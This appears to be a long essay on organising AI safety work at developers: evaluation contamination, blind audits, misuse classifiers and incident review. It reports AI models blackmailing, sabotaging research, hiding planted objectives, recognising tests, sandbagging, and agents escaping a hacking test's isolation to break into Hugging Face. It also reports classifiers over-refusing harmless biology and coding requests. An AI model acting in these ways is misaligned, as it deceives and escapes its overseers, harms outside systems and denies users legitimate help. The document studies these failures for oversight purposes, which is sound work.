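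OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days and spread its work across other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20% of computing power it had promised. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over the alignment work, left for Anthropic that August. Leike had already gone there, and co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*. By July 2026 OpenAI's safety teams reported to a vice-president who was also responsible for research.

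This case is hard to learn from because the team may have suffered from a leadership quarrel as well as from competition for chips. Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman was back within days. Still, the team did not get the computing power, even with a public promise and one of the company's most senior scientists.

Long-term research can also shrink for better reasons. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks function. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had moved towards work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic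 Vision for Interpretability*.

Production pressure could cause this pattern, but Lindsey gives reasons that might also have convinced a team well protected from that pressure. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody had to find out why. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes faults harder to catch by reading what the model writes. Preventing a research group from ever changing its plans would protect it from launch deadlines, but it would also keep the group from acting on good arguments for a change.

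It therefore makes sense to protect the group's budget and its right to choose its questions, while giving it the same code and unreleased models as everyone else. Its members can also spend some months with the training team. The developer should promise the group a share of its current total computing power, and someone outside the research division should measure each month what the group received. Outsiders would find this hard to check now, since Anthropic dropped the part of METR's assessment that covered how the company divides its computing power.

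### How a test stops being good evidence

Alignment researchers need to know whether their training has worked, but a test becomes less informative about a model each time they use it to improve that model.

Kutasov and colleagues saw this when they tried to reduce blackmail by training on cases like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal is offered an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that did not use the unethical option. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

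Those scores suggested the problem was almost solved, but training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research digest, describes it as "quietly degrading the evaluations as a signal".

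Teaching the model reasons generalised better. The researchers built another set of examples in which the user, instead of the AI, faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice based on its constitution. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice improved the three test scores as much as 85 million tokens of cases like the test. The resulting model also had the best overall misbehaviour score on the wider audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered. When Claude did not rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour on the three tests was 19%.

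Anthropic had already released a model with the weaker kind of training, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on cases like the test cut the model's blackmail rate nearly to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. An executive who saw only the blackmail scores could hardly have told the two models apart. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on Anthropic's alignment tests partly reflected its ability to recognise when it was in a test.

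In these experiments, one company evaluated its own methods, mostly on its small and mid-sized models. The optimistic half of the result also needs some caution, because seven months later Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since teaching reasons can work better than drilling cases and still fail in situations that nobody thought to test.

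A test can become misleading even if no one trains on anything like it. Suppose researchers make 20 versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 10% of situations. They test every version on the same 100 cases and keep the one with the best score. By luck alone, that version will typically misbehave in only about 5 of the 100 cases, though it would misbehave in about 10 of 100 new ones. The researchers would report about half the true rate without having done anything improper.

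This matters to Anthropic's process, in which researchers try solutions until one does well on a held-out test. The first result is good evidence, but the fiftieth is weaker because by then the researchers have been using the test to choose their methods. AI agents can make many more attempts than people. In August 2026, agents working as alignment researchers reduced ten measurable faults in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that the tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody had checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

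### Blind audits

A held-out test is useful only if it can find faults that the trainers missed. One way to check this is to plant a fault in a model and see whether people who know nothing about it can find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

One team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high ratings from the scoring models that developers use in reinforcement learning. The team first trained it on artificial documents describing 52 supposed quirks of those scoring models, such as rating recipes higher if they included chocolate, even where it did not belong. The team then trained it to exploit most of the quirks and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited quirks left out of this later training, which suggests that it had learned the general objective as well as how to exploit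 particular quirks.

Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how it got there. Three of them could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure could reflect skill rather than access, but later work also suggests that access matters. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reproduced the hidden objective in a model that anyone can download. After being trained to conceal the objective, the model almost never admitted to it, even when questioned by an AI that already knew what it was.

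People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the 2025 game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic acknowledged that it had developed and tested the agents on the same game, so the test was partly compromised.

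A larger set of planted faults complicates the lesson about access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) hid 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 models and gave an AI agent up to ten guesses at each. The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation and more than 50% with the best tools, which generated many varied prompts without looking inside the model. Tools that did look inside helped mainly with the easier cases, partly because the agent often failed to use their output well.

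One of the 14 behaviours was to give only enthusiastic praise to people who seemed to work at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. An outside tester might never see the praise, and an employee might assume the model treats everyone that way, so a company would benefit from having both kinds of tester compare findings.

The exercise closest to a real release took place in January 2026. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a lighter version of Anthropic's normal audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, judged all five correctly within the two hours allowed. An automated auditor had produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its scores and summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs.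 The evidence against the other two was visible in individual conversations but not in the averages. A release committee that reads only an audit's summary could therefore miss a fault that the audit had found.

The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a harder blind game, auditors judged only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five with more tools.

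### A workable division of the work

The blind audits suggest that testers do better when they know how the trainers made the model, but the training experiments suggest that trainers should know as little as possible about the final tests. Information should therefore flow only from trainers to testers until the company has decided on release.

Many developers would have to change how they work to do this. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, one team develops the methods for training Claude and also tests whether the models stay honest and harmless. Bowman helped write *Teaching Claude Why* and is also an auditor. This overlap brings expertise to the audits, and Anthropic keeps some tests out of training. But researchers cannot forget what they know about a test when they write training data.

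The table gives one possible division. The checkpoints and replacement times are a judgement, since nobody has compared different schedules.

| Material | Who writes it | What the trainers see | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples and scoring rules | Alignment researchers in the training team | Everything | Whenever they find something better |
| Development tests | The same researchers | Every result, after every experiment | As often as they find useful |
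| Held-out tests | Assessors who report outside the research division | A verdict and a general description of any fault, at two or three agreed points | At each major release, and earlier if the trainers see the cases or anyone publishes them |

Trainers can use development tests as much as they like to work quickly, provided that nobody presents the scores as evidence for release. The assessors run the held-out tests themselves. When they give the trainers a verdict, they also send the full results to the executives who decide on release. A trainer who dislikes a result can ask another assessor to check whether the test is broken, but cannot keep having the test rerun until the model passes.

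When a model fails, assessors need to tell the trainers more than "The model sometimes deceives users," which is too vague to help anyone repair it. Assessors who offer nothing more will soon have the empty gun that Woods describes. They can give the trainers some of the conversations in which the model failed and permanently stop using those cases as tests. After the repair, they test the model on cases the trainers have not seen, including some in quite different settings. Otherwise the company may remove only the symptom that the test measured, as happened with Sonnet 4.5.

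For the same reason, replacing a test takes more than new wording. Anthropic has added 70 scenarios to Petri, its automated auditing tool, and released Bloom, which generates fresh sets of tests, so new cases now take little effort to produce. But if the trainers use the same generator to write their examples, the new cases may closely resemble the training data. The assessors need to change the kind of situation as well, for instance from an office email system to a hospital's records. They can keep a small set of old cases to compare one model with the next, as long as they give those scores less weight each time.

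Publishing a test also makes it less useful for evaluating later models. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have been in those models' pretraining data, but it may be in the data of later models. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to check its work could publish each set of held-out cases after the release they helped to decide, and write new ones for the next model.

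The assessors will still need material that only the builders have. Anthropic found that giving its automated auditor real instructions, tools and code from Claude's working environment made the tests much harder to tell from real use. In scenarios about cheating on coding tasks, an AI judge mistook the test for real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The training team can supply this material without learning which tests the assessors will build from it.

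Some knowledge is not written down, and moving people between teams may be the best way to share it. A researcher who has spent a year training models would be good at assessing the next one, and could tell fellow assessors which odd results are worth pursuing. Moving that person back to training is harder, because the company would have to retire every test they had seen.

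## Building safeguards against misuse

Training makes a model less likely to help with something dangerous, but no developer can make it refuse every time, so companies add other safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that its members usually combine several kinds because each has known weaknesses. Most of this work involves changing a product while customers are using it, which is a good reason to place safeguard engineers in the product team, but deciding how much protection is enough is a different kind of task.

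### The layers and who has to build them

Developers can start by removing weapon designs or attack methods from the training data so that the model never learns them. Only the people who assemble the data can do this. However, much dangerous knowledge is also useful. The Forum gives the example of research on pathogens, which a model needs to help with vaccines. A model may also work out a dangerous method by combining harmless facts, so even a thorough filter leaves gaps.

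Refusal training uses the alignment methods already described, so it belongs with the training team, but product staff affect how well it works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards for vetted customers, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The standing instructions Anthropic gives the model on its own website improved the results, so a training team that ignored those instructions would misjudge the product.

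Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. They have to work quickly because the customer is waiting. OpenAI also has a slower checker that reasons about each case. *Exstill* (2026) describes how the company limits the delay by using small, fast classifiers to select what the slow one examines, and by sometimes running it separately from the conversation. When it runs separately, a user may read a harmful answer before the checker flags it. Whoever accepts that risk needs to know how long customers will wait and what each check costs.

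Account checks determine which model abilities each customer can use. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Building these checks requires knowledge of the customers and the sign-up system, and lacking them can cause a company serious problems. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

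Usage monitoring looks for misuse that no single request reveals. It normally requires the developer to keep records of conversations, which some business customers do not allow. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported that Anthropic had opened public testing of a system for these customers, which flags misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. A safety department with no engineers on the business product would probably have had to ask another team to build this system.

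When monitoring finds abuse, someone has to respond by restricting the account, warning the authorities or closing the gap in the safeguards. Tom's Guide reported one such case in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Anthropic planned a team that would watch around the clock for reports of new ways to bypass its safeguards. That team would need access to the live product and permission to change it, even at night.

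### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of these safeguards. It cannot close the account of someone who runs the model on their own computers, or make them keep a classifier on. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights.

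Moonshot measured the effect of cutting the model's hacking skills with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points, about a sixth of a possible 57-point improvement, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

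Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which covered hundreds of kinds of task. The cuts to that training material therefore probably limited what the model newly learned but left what K3 already knew. Only the training team could have made these cuts, because doing so required finding out which material taught the model to attack systems and having an uncut version for comparison.

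The cuts also hurt Moonshot commercially. Its model had been ahead of a rival open model from DeepSeek on the same test, but fell behind the rival's score of 85.7%. Security firms that attack clients' systems with permission may prefer the rival. Nobody has measured how many customers Moonshot lost, and its model still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. But a training team judged only on benchmark scores would have had a reason to leave the material in.

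### One classifier as an engineering choice

Anthropic has published enough about one of its classifiers to show the tradeoffs its engineers made. They begin with a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals. An AI model writes example conversations based on this list, and the engineers train the classifier on them.

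Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. An improved version that year cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% in a test. It still added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

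*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which works in two stages. First, a probe reads the numbers that Claude computes internally while it writes, which takes almost no extra computation because Claude produces them anyway. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the request and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. Engineers need access to the model's internal workings to build a probe, and they built this one for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

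The table compares four safeguard designs that Anthropic tried for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of the testers' questions. Most rounds had eight questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test requests | Share of real requests refused |
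|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final design refuses more real requests than the previous one but costs an eighth as much. That tradeoff is reasonable for a system that has to check everything, and making it requires someone who knows the product's budget.

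Anthropic publicly reported that the refusal rate had fallen by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table, which includes a new test of the older design, shows a fall of only about a third. The main improvement was a reduction in the extra computing required, which Anthropic now puts at about 1% of the computing used to run a model.

The testing is weak evidence that the final design is stronger than the previous one. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final design over about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. If it were no stronger than the previous design, testers making that many attempts would still find at most one such weakness about half the time.

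### A million requests

Even a very accurate classifier will block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose that 10 in every million requests seek serious help with a weapon, and that the classifier catches 95% of them, as the 2025 system did with test attacks. Nobody knows what share it catches in real traffic, since a harmful request that gets through looks like any other. The table treats the published refusal rates as the share of harmless requests blocked.

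| Harmful requests per million | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38% (2025) | 9.5 | 0.5 | 3,800 | 1 in 400 |
| 10 | 0.05% (2026) | 9.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 1 in 54 |
| 100 | 0.05% (2026) | 95 | 5 | 500 | 1 in 6 |

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all requests refused, while Anthropic's announcement describes it as the share of harmless requests refused. Harmful requests are rare enough that the difference hardly matters.

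The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 requests in a million, to the second classifier, which lets more than 99% of them through. If the probe refused them all itself, the product would be unusable for many people. Screening a million requests takes as much extra computing as processing about 10,000 more requests, compared with 237,000 under the 2025 system.

A company shouldn't close an account because of one blocked request. With 10 harmful requests in a million, 53 out of 54 such closures would be mistakes. Fable instead passes a blocked request to a less capable model and tells the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 had previously passed some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling users, who learned of it from a 319-page safety document. After a backlash, Anthropic promised to be more open. Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to improve,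 because users can't report mistakes they don't know about.

Engineers can adjust how readily a classifier blocks requests. Suppose a stricter setting raises the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 99%, but also raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.05% to 0.5%. If 10 in a million requests are harmful, the stricter setting catches 0.4 more of them per million and blocks about 4,500 more harmless ones, or about 11,000 for each additional harmful request caught. That might be worth it to stop a biological attack, but clearly not to stop a minor fraud.

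A better classifier can avoid some of this trade-off. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences. A refusal did not mean that the model had recognised the danger, so these are not detection rates. But they show that two systems can be about equally cautious with dangerous material even when one refuses far more harmless material than the other.

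### What a launch date does to a safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem.

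The classifier blocked almost everything in biology. Waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Production pressure usually threatens to weaken a safeguard, but here it made one too broad, so people asking about their lab results were blocked.

Engineers then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution with internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The classifier still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. To distinguish a worried patient from someone planning an attack, the engineers had to know what patients, doctors and students ask, and they could learn much of that from how people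 used the product.

The safeguards team also needed to be embedded to repair a safeguard quickly. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and their report led to the government's order of 12 June. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. However, the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). A separate department that first had to learn how the classifiers worked could hardly have made this repair in under three weeks.

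### What happened in software security

Software companies had already learned to bring specialists in earlier. Security staff often used to examine a program shortly before release, when a mistake in the basic design was expensive to fix and everyone was waiting to ship. In January 2002, after a series of damaging attacks on Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told the company's staff to put security ahead of new features. From 2004 Microsoft required its main product teams to follow the Security Development Lifecycle, which built security work into design, coding and testing. Each team had a security adviser to consult throughout.

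Windows Vista was the first version of Windows to go through the whole process. Microsoft counted 66 vulnerabilities in its first year, compared with 119 in the first year of Windows XP. This is encouraging, but the company was counting flaws in its own product, and much else had changed between the two versions. Fewer people used Vista, so attackers and researchers had less reason to search it for flaws.

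Survey evidence points the same way. The 2016 State of DevOps survey, by the software company Puppet and the research group DORA, found that the best-performing software teams spent half as much time fixing security problems as the worst. It attributed this to the best teams making security part of their daily work. But the respondents were volunteers describing their own teams, and good teams may do many things well. A team may also spend less time on security fixes because it has overlooked flaws.

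When Microsoft moved specialists closer to the product, a central security team still reviewed each product before release. That final check matters even more for AI safeguards, because a classifier's setting always trades some people's convenience against other people's safety. Engineers can usually fix a software flaw without taking anything useful from customers, and most people will agree that it was a flaw.

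### Who sets the standard

Safeguard engineers can calculate that a stricter setting blocks 11,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one, but they can't determine from technical skill alone whether the public should accept that tradeoff. An engineer on the product team will hear from blocked customers every day but never from the people an attack would hurt, who may not be customers.

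At present the developer decides which requests to block. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a list that sorted cybersecurity work into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and invited criticism. It also described a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks to be more certain of catching the dangerous ones. The company can widen or narrow that margin when it likes.

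Anthropic has already loosened its limits on finding software flaws. In July, it meant to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. Fable 5.1, released in September with stronger hacking abilities, lets every user search source code for flaws. Anthropic had argued that finding flaws generally helps defenders more than attackers, which may well justify the change. But many paying customers also wanted this ability, so such a change should require agreement from someone who is not responsible for revenue.

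The executives who approve a release, and the board above them, should set the acceptable level of harm for each kind of misuse after hearing from assessors outside the product team. They should express it as targets engineers can build to, such as a minimum catch rate on a defined set of attacks and a maximum rate of harmless requests blocked. The engineers can then choose any design that meets both. If no design does, the executives have to decide which limit to relax and record the decision.

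### Who decides that a safeguard works

People who have spent months building a safeguard are badly placed to judge whether it is sufficient. According to SC Media, Fable 5's system card described breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult" but not impossible. Three days after the model's release, the government restricted it because of a report from Amazon.

Anthropic's judgement may still have been right. In its tests, several weaker models could do everything that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The company also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But the public learned of this result only from Anthropic. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relayed reports that officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations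 of AI models. An independent test reassures outsiders much less when the company being tested announces the result.

Who does the testing also matters. Members of the public who attacked the third design in the table for rewards found no single method that drew full answers to every question. Expert testers outside the reward programme found one, after considerable effort and with automated tools. A company that relied on the reward programme alone would have overestimated the design's strength. Anthropic says its outside evaluators' findings contribute to its launch decisions.

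### Resisting requests to loosen a safeguard

After launch, most of the pressure on a safeguard is to loosen it, because customers complain when they are blocked but dangerous requests that get through draw no complaints. Engineers who share the product team's goals will naturally work hardest on helping blocked customers, since everyone around them can see that problem.

Since June, Anthropic has repeatedly announced that its safeguards block fewer requests. After the August biology update, Fable 5.1 came with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before. A classifier will block fewer requests if it gets better at telling patients from attackers, but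 also if somebody quietly makes it more lenient, and customers would be equally pleased either way.

Assessors outside the product team can tell whether a safeguard has become more precise or merely more permissive by running a held-out set of harmful requests through it before and after each change. For the August update, Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on dangerous material, but its announcement gave no catch rate. Publishing that rate beside the 85% figure would have let readers make this judgment themselves.

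Engineers should be able to tighten a safeguard immediately when they discover an attack, but should need the assessors' agreement to loosen it. Similarly, Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks lets reviewers raise the calculated score but not lower it. Emergency blocks also do harm, for example when a hospital's security staff can no longer get help, so the assessors should review each one within a few weeks.

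None of this is possible once a developer has published a model's weights. British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot decided what to remove, wrote the test, and judged that 81% was low enough. Its training team had to do the removal, but outside testers could have judged the result before Moonshot released the weights.

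## Reviewing incidents

Some safeguards will fail however well a company builds and tests them, and someone then has to find out why. The engineers who run the failed system know the most about it and can act fastest, but they or the executives above them may have caused the failure. A serious review therefore has to start with insiders and pass to someone else partway through.

### The steps of a review

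The team that runs the system should notice the problem, contain it and preserve the records, because these jobs require speed and access to the machines. Somebody else should notify the people affected, investigate, publish the findings and check the repairs, because those jobs can embarrass the team.

| Step | Who should lead | What can go wrong under a different lead |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The team that runs the system | An outsider sees the signs later or misses them |
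| Contain it | The same team | Damage spreads while people wait for permission |
| Preserve the records | The same team, which gives someone else a copy that day | Repairs destroy evidence before anyone copies it |
| Notify those affected | A senior safety officer outside the team | The team waits until it is certain, or hopes the harm is minor |
| Investigate | Reviewers who had no part in the decisions under review | The team takes its own assumptions for granted |
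| Publish | The same reviewers | The team leaves out what makes it look careless |
| Check the repairs | Someone who neither designed nor built them | The team marks a repair as finished when it is only planned |

Containing a problem can destroy the evidence of it, since the quickest repair is often to wipe the affected machines. With AI agents, the loss may be permanent, because usually only the company running the agent has records of its written reasoning and browsing history. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing reviews of AI incidents rely mostly on public information, which doesn't include those records.

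The investigation suffers most if the team involved in the incident leads it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues from past disasters that accidents come from several causes acting together, including incentives and constant rush, often with no single root cause. A team that reviews itself will tend to find the causes it can fix, such as a broken component, rather than those it has little power over, such as deadlines or staffing.

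### Why American crash investigators left the transport department

The United States created its National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA wrote the safety rules, certified aircraft and ran air traffic control, so the NTSB's investigators might have to conclude that their own department had helped cause a crash.

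In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, but the crew landed the plane. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA did not order them, and left the manufacturer to arrange changes to the door voluntarily. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The manufacturer's records listed the agreed changes to that aircraft's door as complete, but workers had not made all of them.

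Congress made the NTSB fully independent from April 1975, reasoning that investigators have to criticise government agencies and their officials, and cannot do so properly from inside one of those agencies. Independence alone would not have prevented the Paris crash, because investigators had already found the fault and the regulator had not acted on it. The NTSB still cannot order repairs, but it publishes its recommendations, the Department of Transportation has to answer them within 90 days, and the NTSB publicly records whether it finds the answer acceptable.

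The NTSB also relies heavily on insiders. It invites the manufacturer and the airline to join an investigation as "parties", and their engineers help to collect and explain the facts. The parties take no part in the NTSB's analysis or its decision about probable cause, and lawyers and insurers may not represent them. An outside reviewer of an AI incident could use the developer's engineers in the same way.

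### Why pilots report near misses to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

In 1975 the FAA set up a programme to collect reports of near misses. Pilots were wary of it, because they would be confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA knew a lot about aviation and had no power to punish pilots, so it took over collecting the reports in April 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. The FAA generally does not penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents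 or crimes.

NASA has since received more than two million reports. These can reveal a danger before it kills anyone, but they cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

Staff at an AI company would be reluctant to report near misses to the manager who decides their pay, just as pilots were reluctant to report theirs to the FAA, which could penalise them. The company could instead use a confidential channel run by people with no say over promotions or launches. Developers could also send these reports to a shared outside body that cannot fine them. That body would need enough technical knowledge to recognise the same fault in reports from two companies.

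### Reviews that teams run themselves

After most failures at software companies, the engineers who run the service write an account of what happened themselves, and their colleagues avoid blaming anyone for it. John Allspaw popularised this "blameless" review at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes Google's version, in which engineers decide in advance which events require a review, such as lost data or an outage that users notice, and assume that everyone acted with good intentions on the information they had.

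Blameless reviews work because engineers who expect punishment will hide the details that explain the failure. They are also quick, and the people who learn the lessons are the ones who have to apply them. Google has senior engineers check whether each draft review goes deep enough, which gives small incidents some outside scrutiny without an outside investigator.

Blameless internal review is less suitable when a manager's decision may be among the causes. Engineers can readily write that they misread a graph, but will find it harder to write that a vice-president restarted the system too early. Reviewers who avoid assigning blame may also avoid asking who had the authority to stop the system. And people harmed outside the company have little reason to trust the company's own account.

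A team-run review suits an incident that stayed inside the company or caused small, reversible harms, such as a filter that blocked harmless questions for an afternoon. Confidential reporting suits events that harmed nobody but could have, especially if the same thing may be happening elsewhere. An investigation led by outsiders suits the rare serious accident. This division rests mostly on experience. Commercial flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, instruments and training contributed along with incident review, and no randomized study has compared different kinds of investigator.

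### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 called for a serious investigation. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. It ran many copies of the models as agents, each meant to work alone and without open internet access. The agents found ways to communicate and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems.

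OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led on-call staff to a message board that agents in a hacking test were using, but the staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Responders took the damaged service offline, saved its storage and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day the agents had started another message board. The leaders handling the outage had not known about the earlier board or had not understood what it meant.

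Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The two companies did not compare evidence until 20 July, after another alert, when they concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public a day later.

OpenAI's staff noticed the problem several times but failed to pass on what they knew, and they treated an agent that had escaped its limits as a fault in one service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the company's failure to act on these signs. OpenAI agrees that some of the signs should have prompted an earlier response.

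On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company has since changed the rule for its most severe alerts. Responders now have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, where the *Columbia* investigators thought it belonged.

### What OpenAI examined and what it asked METR to do

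OpenAI examined how the agents got out, why its safeguards did not stop them and how training might have encouraged them. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check the main findings. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the review, as OpenAI (2026) announced when it first disclosed the incident.

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed terms with METR for an outside investigation of part of the incident. Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carried it out. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation in detail.

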